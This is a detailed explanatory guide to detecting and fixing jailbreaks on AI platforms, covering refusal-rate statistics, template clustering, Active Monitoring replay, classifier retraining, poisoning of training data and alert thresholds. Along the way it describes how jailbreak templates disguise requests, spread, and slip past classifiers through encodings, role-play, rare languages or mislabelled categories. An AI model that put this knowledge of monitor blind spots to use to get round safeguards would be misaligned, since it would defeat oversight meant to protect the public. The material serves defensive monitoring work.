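Suppose a platform receives 2,000 requests a day in one harm category, such as fraud, and the model normally refuses 90% of them. One day it refuses only 80%. If the requests are independent, the daily rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance can't explain a ten-point fall. An analyst groups the requests by shared text and finds this:

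| | Requests | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that share one template | 250 | 20 | 230 | 8% |
| All other requests | 1,750 | 1,575 | 175 | 90% |
| Whole category | 2,000 | 1,595 | 405 | 80% |

The model's refusal rate on all the other requests is unchanged. At the usual rate, it would have refused 225 of the 250 requests that share the template, but it refused 20. The difference of 205 accounts for the entire fall in refusals.

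The size of the fall depends on how common the template is and how well it works:

fall in refusal rate = template's share of requests × (usual refusal rate − template's refusal rate)

In the example, the fall is 12.5% × 82 points, or about 10 points. By the same formula, the platform could have noticed as early as when the template made up 2.4% of the category, or about 50 requests a day, because that share produces a fall of two points, or about three standard deviations.

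Without the breakdown by category, the analyst would probably have missed the drop in refusals. If the whole platform handles a million requests a day and refuses 1% of them, 205 fewer refusals would lower the overall rate only to 0.98%.

The sample dashboard sends an alert when the refusal rate changes by a quarter. That rule would have missed this jailbreak, because a fall from 90% to 80% is a change of only a ninth. The number of answered requests, however, doubled from 200 to 405. An alert on that number is therefore better for a category that the model nearly always refuses.

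A change in the model or its filters can also lower the refusal rate. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity of responses in WildChat fell in June 2023 and stayed lower, while users' messages hardly changed. They attribute this to model updates. An update can also make a model more permissive. Filters can change even more abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues' new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an earlier one flagged 0.38%. An update would normally affect many kinds of request, but the table shows a change in only one group.

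Routing can also produce a false fall in the recorded block rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. If the log stored only the final outcome, a blocked request could appear as an answered one.

The 250 requests in the table could also come from a new app whose fixed instructions the platform doesn't yet remove. The analyst has to read the payloads and judge whether the model would normally refuse them.

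The refusal rate for a category also misses requests that the platform has put in the wrong category. If a template disguises a fraud request well enough that the classifier labels it creative writing, the refusal rate for fraud won't change. Assigning categories from the response as well as the prompt would catch some of these cases.

### A fast-growing cluster

A jailbreak can also show up as a cluster of near-identical prompts from accounts with no visible connection. A template that goes from 3 accounts to 6, 12 and then 24 on successive days is spreading, even if its share of total traffic is still tiny.

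Searching for new clusters more often gives the platform more chances to find a jailbreak template while it is circulating. A template that circulates for 42 days, the average for small clusters in Shen and colleagues' study, would appear in six weekly searches but only one or two monthly ones.

Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other. For 1,405 prompts, that means just under a million comparisons, which is easy. A large platform has far too many prompts to compare every pair, so it could run the method only on prompts that led to flagged responses, or use embeddings to find likely matches first.

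Comparing whole prompts works less well for short templates. If a 20-token template carries a 60-token payload, only a quarter of the prompt stays the same from one user to the next. Having a language model replace the payload with a blank before the comparison should help.

Harmless prompts spread the same way. About 91% of the shared prompts that Shen and colleagues collected weren't jailbreaks, and the ordinary prompts closest in meaning to jailbreaks often asked ChatGPT to play a character. A sudden cluster of long role-play prompts is therefore quite likely to come from a harmless new game.

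The best way to tell a game from a jailbreak is to look at the payloads. Players mostly ask for the next scene, while people using a jailbreak ask for things the model normally refuses, often on several unrelated subjects. If 1% of all requests fall into a harm category but 60% of those in the new cluster do, the cluster needs urgent attention.

A cluster may also come from one person with many accounts, as with the explicit role-play that Clio exposed. Closing the accounts can stop that person, at least for a while, but it does much less against a template that strangers are copying from a forum, because new people will keep submitting the same text.

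### Two detectors that disagree

When two detection systems classify the same traffic differently, at least one of them is probably wrong. Tamkin and colleagues used this idea to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model give each conversation in a random sample from Claude.ai a concern score from 1 to 5. Clio grouped the conversations by meaning, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

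Across clusters, the correlation between the two was r = 0.71, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives 0.5, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The clusters where they disagreed revealed several weaknesses in the classifiers:

- **Flagged too rarely.** The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.
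- **Flagged too often.** Harmless requests for help with résumés set off the classifiers, perhaps because résumés contain the sort of personal details that people use to track someone. So did programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer, but a model produced that score too, and it contains errors. When the classifiers missed a conversation, the user didn't necessarily get what they asked for, since Claude may have refused.

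Most of these disagreements come from long-standing weaknesses in the classifiers rather than a new jailbreak. A classifier that confuses dragons with violence this week will probably do it again next week. To find new jailbreaks, the platform should track how the gap changes. If a cluster's average concern score rises from 2 to 4 in a week while the classifiers still flag only 5% of its conversations, users have probably found something the classifiers don't recognise.

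This works best with two different kinds of detector, because classifiers trained on the same examples tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier that reads the text with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it generates text. The two seemed to pick up partly different information, and together they were more accurate than either alone. The researchers measured this on a fixed set of existing jailbreaks, so the advantage may differ for new ones.

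Some disagreement between detectors is deliberate. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, a classifier that needed little compute screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which cleared most of what it received. An alert for disagreement between the two would go off constantly. Detectors may also apply different rules, or only one may have been updated, so the analyst should check their versions and thresholds before reading any conversations.

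### Reports from outside

Sometimes a platform hears about a jailbreak before noticing it in the traffic. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and stolen keys. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 to people who report a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. The programme also aims to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

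Because Anthropic knows that participants in the bounty programme are trying to break its safeguards, it can also check whether its monitors detect the attacks that succeed. Participants use a separate model name, which should make it easy to keep their attacks out of the baseline for ordinary users.

Outside claims of a jailbreak can be hard to judge, as two June 2026 reports about Fable 5 show. Shortly after the model's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic didn't consider it a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said that some of the posted responses hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained general information that was already public.

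The other report came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. News of this led the US government to impose export controls, after which Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. CNAS, writing while the model was still unavailable, described the severity as contested.

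Most jailbreaks that people post online may not work on a particular model. When Gasmi and colleagues tested their 198 jailbreaks on nine commercial models, the success rate was only about 1–3%, depending on which online platform they came from. Jailbreaks that worked on one model often failed on others, so an AI platform has to test each report on its own models.

If the platform stores prompts, it can also search them for the reported template. The results show when people started using it, how many accounts have tried it and how often the model answered. The share of requests that the model answered is better evidence that the template works than a surge in use after a public post, which shows only that people have read the post.

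A 30-day store will often still contain the first uses, because prompts took an average of 23 days to get from Reddit or Discord to the prompt-sharing websites. But one cluster in Shen and colleagues' study took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, and by then a 30-day store would have lost its early history. The researchers think the delay was intentional, because members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly.

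If several reports arrive together, those about public templates should usually be handled first, since other users may already be copying the templates. A draft severity scale from Anthropic similarly gives a public technique the highest score for "discoverability", while a technique that a trusted reporter has kept confidential scores zero.

### Jailbreaks that nobody shares

A single-use jailbreak will escape most of these methods. It has no copies to form a cluster, and nobody posts it on a forum. One extra answer among 2,000 requests lowers the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points, far too little to stand out from daily variation of 0.7 points. The platform can catch the jailbreak itself only by recognising the single harmful exchange. A detector that catches 20% of successful uses would miss four out of five single-use jailbreaks.

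The failed attempts that come before a successful jailbreak may be easier to see than the jailbreak itself. Cunningham and colleagues' testers sent an average of about 53,000 queries for each serious weakness they found in the older system. They wanted a single attack that would get answers to several difficult questions, so someone who wants only one answer would probably need far fewer attempts. Even so, a run of refused and reworded requests from one account is often the best available clue to a jailbreak that never spreads to other users.

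Grouping jailbreaks by tactic instead of wording has limited value, because many would still have few similar examples in the traffic. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted tactics from real chat logs and sorted them into clusters, but the 20 largest clusters contained only a small fraction of the tactics.

Even in places where people share prompts, many jailbreaks serve only one purpose. When Piet and colleagues cleaned Shen and colleagues' collection, they removed 1,036 of 2,674 prompts in one step for being single-purpose scripts, many of them long stories meant to produce explicit content. A single-purpose script can still spread and form a cluster if enough people want the same thing.

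How much the missed cases matter depends on the harm. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers public universal jailbreaks the most important threat, because it expects an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once would provide little of that help. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. Where one answer could do serious damage, a platform should put more of its effort into scoring every response, since comparing accounts is unlikely to reveal a jailbreak that only one person uses.

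## Confirming a new jailbreak and updating the classifiers

A harmful response to a prompt that seemed harmless may be a single bad answer or may come from a template that will work for thousands of people. An analyst can find out by replacing the prompt's payload with other harmful requests. Piet and colleagues automated this check and named it Active Monitoring. If the template is reusable, the platform has to update its classifiers without blocking too many ordinary users.

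### Replaying a suspected template

Active Monitoring has four steps:

1. A moderation tool reads every response, and the system keeps only the prompts that led to harmful ones. This is cheap, and it removes most ordinary traffic before the expensive steps.
2. A language model separates the template from the payload. It returns a copy of the payload, along with a copy of the prompt that has a placeholder in the payload's place. If one of the two is wrong, the system can often recover the template from the other. The small model that the researchers used, GPT-4o-mini, was right 95% of the time.
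3. The system puts ten test payloads into the template, one at a time, and sends each prompt to a model. Each payload asks for a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm.
4. The moderation tool identifies the type of harm in each response, and the system counts the distinct types. A template that produces five or more counts as a jailbreak.

The researchers picked test payloads that models consistently refused on their own but answered when combined with well-known jailbreaks. A harmful response in step 3 is therefore evidence that the template works as a jailbreak.

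The system counts types of harm because the number of harmful responses can be misleading. Suppose a user has written a long, violent story that only works as a request for more violence. When the system replaces what looks like the payload, the model often continues the story anyway. All ten responses are harmful but contain the same type of harm, so the story scores 1.

| What the original prompt contained | What usually happens in the ten replays | Distinct harm types |
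|---|---|---|
| A reusable template | The model answers most of the test payloads | 5 to 10 |
| A story written for one purpose | The model ignores the test payloads and continues the story | 1 |
| A harmful request that the model happened to answer | The model refuses the test payloads | 0 or 1 |

A weak template can fail the test by chance. If a template works 80% of the time and the ten attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of producing at least five types of harm. The chance falls to 62% for a template that works half the time and to 15% for one that works 30% of the time. A template with a 30% success rate is still dangerous, because users can retry. If the platform sent each payload three times and counted any success, that template would have a 91% chance of being confirmed. The platform should also send each payload three times without the template, to check that the model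 still refuses it.

Piet and colleagues replayed the templates on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A platform should instead replay them on the model version that gave the original response.

Some serious jailbreaks would also get low scores because they work in only one field. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class. A template that worked for every kind of cyberattack and nothing else would be universal, but Active Monitoring might give it a score of 1. To catch it, a platform needs a second set of payloads that cover different tasks within cybersecurity. Anthropic's draft severity scale measures breadth similarly, by counting the distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which a jailbreak works. The scale also gives its lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools attackers already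 have, however broad it is.

### How well the test works

To test their detectors, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. They simulated most of the jailbreak traffic. They used 188 archived copies of the JailbreakChat website to estimate how many votes each of 76 templates had on each day, then drew ten jailbreaks a day, favouring templates that were popular or rising fast. This produced about 3,000 examples. The other 900 came from jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected from online communities and Piet's team had checked. Nearly every jailbreak contained a different harmful request, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests. The benign prompts were real ones from WildChat.

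At a false positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives 4.1%, the share it missed, as the true positive rate (recall). Recall fell to 81.5% when the researchers also counted failed jailbreak attempts. They consider this acceptable because a failed attempt does no harm and attackers will probably reuse an effective template with another payload.

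Many of the false positives were harmful requests that Mistral had answered without a jailbreak, and it tended to give harmful answers again when the system swapped in the test payloads. Others came from the moderation tool, which sometimes flagged harmless text because of words such as "wound".

Active Monitoring is most useful for attacks that look unlike anything in the training data. The researchers tried two families of automatically generated jailbreaks that were absent from their dataset, and compared the results with those of a detector that reads only the prompt:

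| Unfamiliar attack | Successful attacks caught by Active Monitoring | Successful attacks caught by the prompt detector |
|---|---|---|
| First family | 51% | 10% |
| Second family | 79% | 14% |

Even here, Active Monitoring missed between a fifth and a half of the successful attacks, mostly because the language model in step 2 couldn't separate template from payload when part of the prompt was nonsense. When the model fails to separate them, an analyst could mark the template by hand and run the replay again.

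### Drift and weekly retraining

Piet and colleagues made the prompt detector by fine-tuning a small Llama model on the first month of data. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The researchers attribute the drift to an arms race in which developers train their models to resist known jailbreaks and users look for new ones. The detector's confidence fell gradually, which suggested a remedy that would take few resources.

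Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers then train a new detector on those labels together with all the earlier data. Machine-learning researchers call this self-training, and it requires no human labels after the first month. These are the results over the whole test period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Detector | Recall |
|---|---|
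| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% |

Weekly self-training cut the number of missed jailbreaks from 42 to 3 per 1,000, and paying people to label every prompt would not have improved on that.

A detector can improve by training on its own labels when each change to a jailbreak template is small enough for the previous version to recognise most uses of it. Suppose 100 people use a slightly altered template and the detector recognises it in 90 cases. The next version trains on 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so it will probably learn the alteration and catch nearly all later uses. If the template is so unfamiliar that the detector recognises it in only 10 cases, the next version trains on 90 examples wrongly labelled harmless, and the mistake becomes harder to undo.

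The quality of the first detector matters for the same reason. When the researchers started with only a week of human labels, self-training could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, its recall was 97.3%, compared with 99.8% with correct labels. Less frequent retraining lowered recall, and retraining every two months gave 95.5%, the same as no retraining.

Retraining the detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about, to save money, also made it slightly worse. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for the detector that was never retrained. The detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least certain about, so training on only those prompts increases the proportion of wrong labels.

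Active Monitoring can correct some of the labels that self-training gets wrong. Of the jailbreaks that the weekly detector missed, 57% produced a harmful response, and Active Monitoring caught three-quarters of those. Its higher false positive rate makes it unsuitable for labelling training data automatically, so the researchers suggest passing its findings to analysts.

These results depend on the kind of attack in the dataset. Piet and colleagues considered only reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and sent in a single message, and they assumed that nobody was adapting to the detector. On a real platform, blocking a template gives its users a reason to change it, which could make drift faster and less gradual. The simulated data probably also helps the detector, because the 3,000 examples come from 76 templates, an average of about 39 uses each. The weekly figures are therefore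 good evidence that regular retraining helps, but a platform shouldn't expect to catch 99.7% of jailbreaks by doing the same.

### Training on a few examples

Self-training requires a steady supply of similar jailbreaks, but a platform that has just confirmed a new template may have only one or two examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model to write many more, a step they call "proliferation". The model reads an observed jailbreak and produces variants in the same style with other harmful requests. The platform then trains its classifier on the variants and ordinary harmless prompts.

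The tests covered six kinds of attack, including requests in code, requests inside fictional or technical documents, and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. The defences had one successful example of each kind, and the language model made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of it. Fine-tuning a classifier on the results reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, which were not among the examples, by 93.6%.

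Most of the benefit came from the number of variants. Without variants, the fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of attacks on average, counting both the familiar and the altered versions. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each kind of attack, it let through about 1.3%. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants cut the attacks' success rate by about 40%.

Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text-matching rules. Given one example of each attack, the model wrote rules that made familiar attacks more than 15 times less likely to succeed, but the rules worked much less well against altered versions. Rules can be deployed quickly, so while the new classifier is being trained, they are a good stopgap against a public template that people are copying word for word.

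The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge from this experiment. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but the researchers had also trained the classifier on harmless prompts from WildChat. Its false positive rate might be higher on a platform whose users ask about other things.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a more realistic test of the method. The company took about 16,000 prompts that testers had written to attack its classifiers and split them by date. Splitting by date matters because the later attacks came from people who had kept developing their techniques. After training on variants of the earlier half, the classifier let through 0.53% of the attacks in the later half, down from 11%. However, it also wrongly flagged 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic suggests adding more harmless biology questions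 to the training data.

A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one or two hours to evaluate, but getting it into production could take days. How much that delay matters depends on how often new jailbreaks appear:

share of time exposed = days needed to find and fix a jailbreak ÷ average days between new jailbreaks

If a serious new jailbreak appears every 50 days and each takes ten days to find and fix, the platform is exposed 20% of the time. Finding and fixing each one in five days would halve the exposure, but training the classifier in ten minutes instead of 40 would make almost no difference. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks of its protected models to be available at most 10–20% of the time.

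Peng and colleagues warn that fast updates are a poor defence where one answer can do great damage, because the fix comes only after the jailbreak has first been used. Fast updates work better against misuse that requires a long series of answers.

### Specialised classifiers and general models

A platform could also use a detector that is less likely to need rescuing by an update. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared specialised products with general language models that they simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plainly worded prompts, ranging from benign to harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. These are some of the results:

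| Detector | Type | Recall on jailbreaks | Recall on plain harmful requests | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo | Specialised, built on GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

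The headings of the two recall columns appear to be swapped in the paper's summary, so the table above follows the paper's breakdown by type of harm.

LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request when they were worded plainly. It had apparently learned what common jailbreaks look like but little about what makes a request harmful. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also missed attacks that used simple changes of encoding, although they detected some much more elaborate ones. The general models were better at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms.

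Recall also depends heavily on which attacks a test includes. Piet and colleagues measured a recall of 86.9% for Prompt Guard on their own data, at a 1% false positive rate. Its recall on BELLS was 54.5%, but the set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough.

BELLS tested five specialised products and models that are now old. It left out the private classifiers that large AI developers use and covered only single messages. It measured neither speed nor cost, which are the main reasons for using a small classifier. A sensible approach is to have a general model read suspicious exchanges afterwards and to train the fast classifier on what it finds.

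General models often answer requests they can recognise as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of such prompts and Mistral Large for more than half. For these models, a separate call asking the same model to judge the request would have caught many of the failures.

### Updating a classifier in service

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor automated most of this work for a classifier that protects its customers' AI products. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and the system handled 14 of them. The threats were either new jailbreak techniques or requests for help with subjects that the classifier had never learned to flag, such as illegal gambling.

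Sangfor's security staff start each update by confirming that the threat is real, describing it and supplying at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. Automated checks remove mislabelled examples and give priority to those that the current classifier gets wrong. The update takes 16 hours, or 24 if the new classifier needs a second round of training. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on the same job.

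The harmless half deserves as much care as the harmful half. If every role-play prompt in the training data is a jailbreak, the classifier will learn that role-play is dangerous. Sangfor's original classifier had this problem:

| Threat | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |
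| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |

A team that looked only at recall would have missed that the classifier was blocking two-thirds of the harmless role-play prompts in the test, and so would have seen no need for the role-play update. Sangfor's system applies the style of a new jailbreak technique to harmless requests, and for a new subject it writes harmless questions, such as how to discourage someone from gambling.

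The system releases a new classifier only if it passes a test based on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The new classifier must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. After two failures, a person takes over. This happened once, with an attack in a language that was rare in the training data of the models that generated the examples. Each new version starts from the same base model and trains on everything kept from earlier updates, so staff can undo a bad update by going back to the previous version.

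People also have to start the process because automatic triggers miss some threats. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a classifier that updates itself when it detects prompts unlike its training data. In the paper's own tests on ten jailbreak methods, the classifier reached full protection after a median of two updates. When Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation, because the prompts were written in ordinary language. A customer's complaint that something harmful got through may be the only warning of such a gap.

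Passing the F1 test isn't enough to justify releasing a classifier. Suppose half of a test set is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its precision on that set is also 95%, so its F1 score is 95 and it passes. On a platform with a million harmless requests a day, a classifier with the same false positive rate would block 50,000 of them.

### Releasing the update

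The best check is therefore a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores live traffic but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate this way, before any user could feel the effects. The platform should run the old classifier on the same requests and break the results down by subject, as in this invented example:

| Requests in one day | Number | Flagged by the old classifier | Flagged by the new classifier |
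|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions about security | 20,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The 200 extra flags raise the total by only a fifth, but they all fall on people who ask about security, who would see three times as many blocks as before. An analyst should read a sample of the extra flags to find out how many are mistakes. If most are, the team can add similar harmless questions to the training data and try again.

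Sometimes a company accepts more false positives in order to block a new jailbreak. When Anthropic retrained a classifier for Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers reported their bypass, the new version blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. A later update can reduce such errors. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, consulted experts and retrained it. In testing, the updated system diverted about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model. There was a lot of room for improvement because Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked.

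#### Guarding against poisoned data

An attacker can plant misleading examples in the user traffic that a classifier learns from. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that tampering with 1% of the training data could make a classifier reject nearly all harmless prompts of a chosen kind, or miss most harmful prompts under certain conditions. This is a serious problem for self-training. Piet and colleagues thought that slow drift would protect their detector from poisoning, but they assumed that nobody was trying to mislead it.

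Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The first used a language model to screen reported jailbreaks before they entered the process. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second generated the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. In one test, this reduced the classifier's rejection rate for harmless legal questions from 98% to zero. The researchers expect more determined attackers to get past both defences.

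Human confirmation also helps guard against poisoning, which is partly why Ming and colleagues keep it. A platform can also limit how many training examples come from any one account or linked group of accounts. Before each release, it should test the classifier on a fixed set of prompts labelled by its own staff and never used for training. The set needs harmless prompts on many subjects and in many formats, because a poisoned classifier may look normal except in the area the attacker chose.

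#### Going live and searching the past

If the new classifier passes, the platform can release it to a small share of traffic first and keep the old version ready to restore. The speed of the release should depend on how much harm the jailbreak could do. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. It has also said that fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months, because the fix can require a new kind of defence.

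The platform should then search its stored traffic for earlier uses of the template. Matching the template's text will find exact copies, and the new classifier can find reworded ones. The classifier is better run only on requests that resemble the template in wording or meaning, because running it on everything would produce too many false alarms. With 30 million stored requests and a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would flag about 15,000 harmless ones. Reviewers should then read the matches that the model answered.

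This search can change the team's assessment of the incident. If the jailbreak was first used three weeks ago and the model answered 400 requests, the team has to assess those answers for harm and review the accounts involved. If only the person who reported the jailbreak used it, the team may have updated the classifier before anyone else found it. The team can also test the new classifier on reworded versions of the jailbreak found in the search, provided it hasn't already trained on them.

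The search has to start promptly if the platform deletes text after 30 days, because each day of delay removes a day of evidence. If a cloud host stores the traffic, the developer would have to give the host the template or the new classifier and ask it to search.

#### Telling other companies

Other companies may be exposed to the same template, particularly if they run the same model. A useful report to them would include the template without any user's payload, the models it worked on, its success rate, and the date of the first known use. Reports should be shared privately until the fix is complete, because publishing a template lets anyone copy it.

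Companies also need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has also promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

AI companies can also learn about jailbreaks from outside testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

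## Setting alert thresholds and estimating what is missed

Most classifiers and monitors produce a score, so a platform has to choose the score at which an analyst looks at an account. Lowering this threshold catches more misuse and creates more false alarms. The number of each depends heavily on how much misuse there is.

### Why most alerts about rare misuse are false

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive. A test with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of the abusive accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged accounts are abusive, a precision of 8%. The general formula is:

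precision = (b × recall) ÷ (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

Here b is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive. The same test performs very differently at different base rates:

| Abusive accounts per million | Abusive accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
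| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

With 100 abusive accounts, raising recall to 100% would increase precision to only 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would increase precision to 47%.

A low false positive rate for messages can produce a high one for accounts. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of at least one flag. A platform that reviews accounts should therefore measure false positives by account.

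### Adding a second test

A second test can remove many false alarms before a person sees them. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 1,090 accounts the first test flagged, it keeps 81 abusive ones and 50 harmless ones. Precision rises to 62%, and reviewers have 131 accounts to read. But the platform misses nine more abusive accounts, so overall recall falls to 81%.

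Used alone, the second test would wrongly flag about 50,000 accounts, but it is useful because it runs only on accounts the first test has flagged. The first test doesn't need to be accurate either, if a flag leads only to a closer look. In the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues tried on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then cleared more than 99% of the traffic sent on.

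OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a family of models, describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether the response breaks the rules.

### When two tests make the same mistakes

The precision of 62% depends on the two tests making independent errors. If both react to any mention of toxins, a toxicologist who sets off the first will probably set off the second as well. Here is how much difference that could make:

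| Second test's errors | Abusive accounts kept | Harmless accounts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first test's | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Flags everything that the first test flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

To find out which row applies, the platform should measure the second test's false positive rate on harmless accounts that the first test flagged. A rate measured on ordinary accounts will probably be too low.

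Shared errors also matter when a platform acts on a flag from either of two checks. OpenAI reports that its monitor for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 74.9% on cybersecurity prompts and 79.8% on the model's responses. If the errors were independent, only 5% of harmful conversations would get past both checks, but the overall miss rate was 19.4%. In biology, the miss rate would be 1.3% with independent errors, but it was 5.2%. In both fields, the monitor missed about four times as much as it would have if the errors were independent. This comparison assumes that both checks covered the same conversations and that the overall figure counts a flag from either one.

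OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that their errors are less alike. A platform could also pair a text classifier with a system that uses only payment and network details.

### Choosing a threshold from capacity and cost

Imagine that the first test gives every account a monthly score between 0 and 1. The platform could choose any of these thresholds:

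| Threshold | Abusive accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision | Extra harmless accounts for each extra abusive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 250 | 22% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 38 |
| 0.60 | 97 | 8,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

Four reviewers who each handle 100 accounts a month could keep up with the 320 flags at a threshold of 0.90, but not with the 1,090 at 0.80. At the lower threshold, abusive accounts would wait in a growing queue, so the extra recall would not lead to reviewers catching more of them.

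Capacity determines what the team can do this month, while the cost of each error determines whether it should have more capacity. It is worth lowering the threshold as long as:

extra abusive accounts × cost of missing one > extra harmless accounts × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs $20, including the reviewer's time and the inconvenience to a wrongly flagged user, and missing a spam account costs $400. One miss then costs as much as 20 false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 is worthwhile because it adds only 10 false alarms for each extra spam account caught. Lowering it again to 0.80 adds 38 for each extra account, which is more than the 20 that would justify the change.

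The overall precision at 0.80 can hide this because it is 8%, and the platform needs only about 5% to break even. But of the 770 accounts that the last step adds, only 20 (2.6%) are abusive.

Now suppose the abuse is data theft and each miss costs $100,000, as much as 5,000 false alarms. Even the lowest threshold in the table is then worth using, although 99% of the accounts it flags are harmless. If the team can't review 8,000 accounts, it needs a second automated test or more staff.

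### Accepting more false alarms for severe harms

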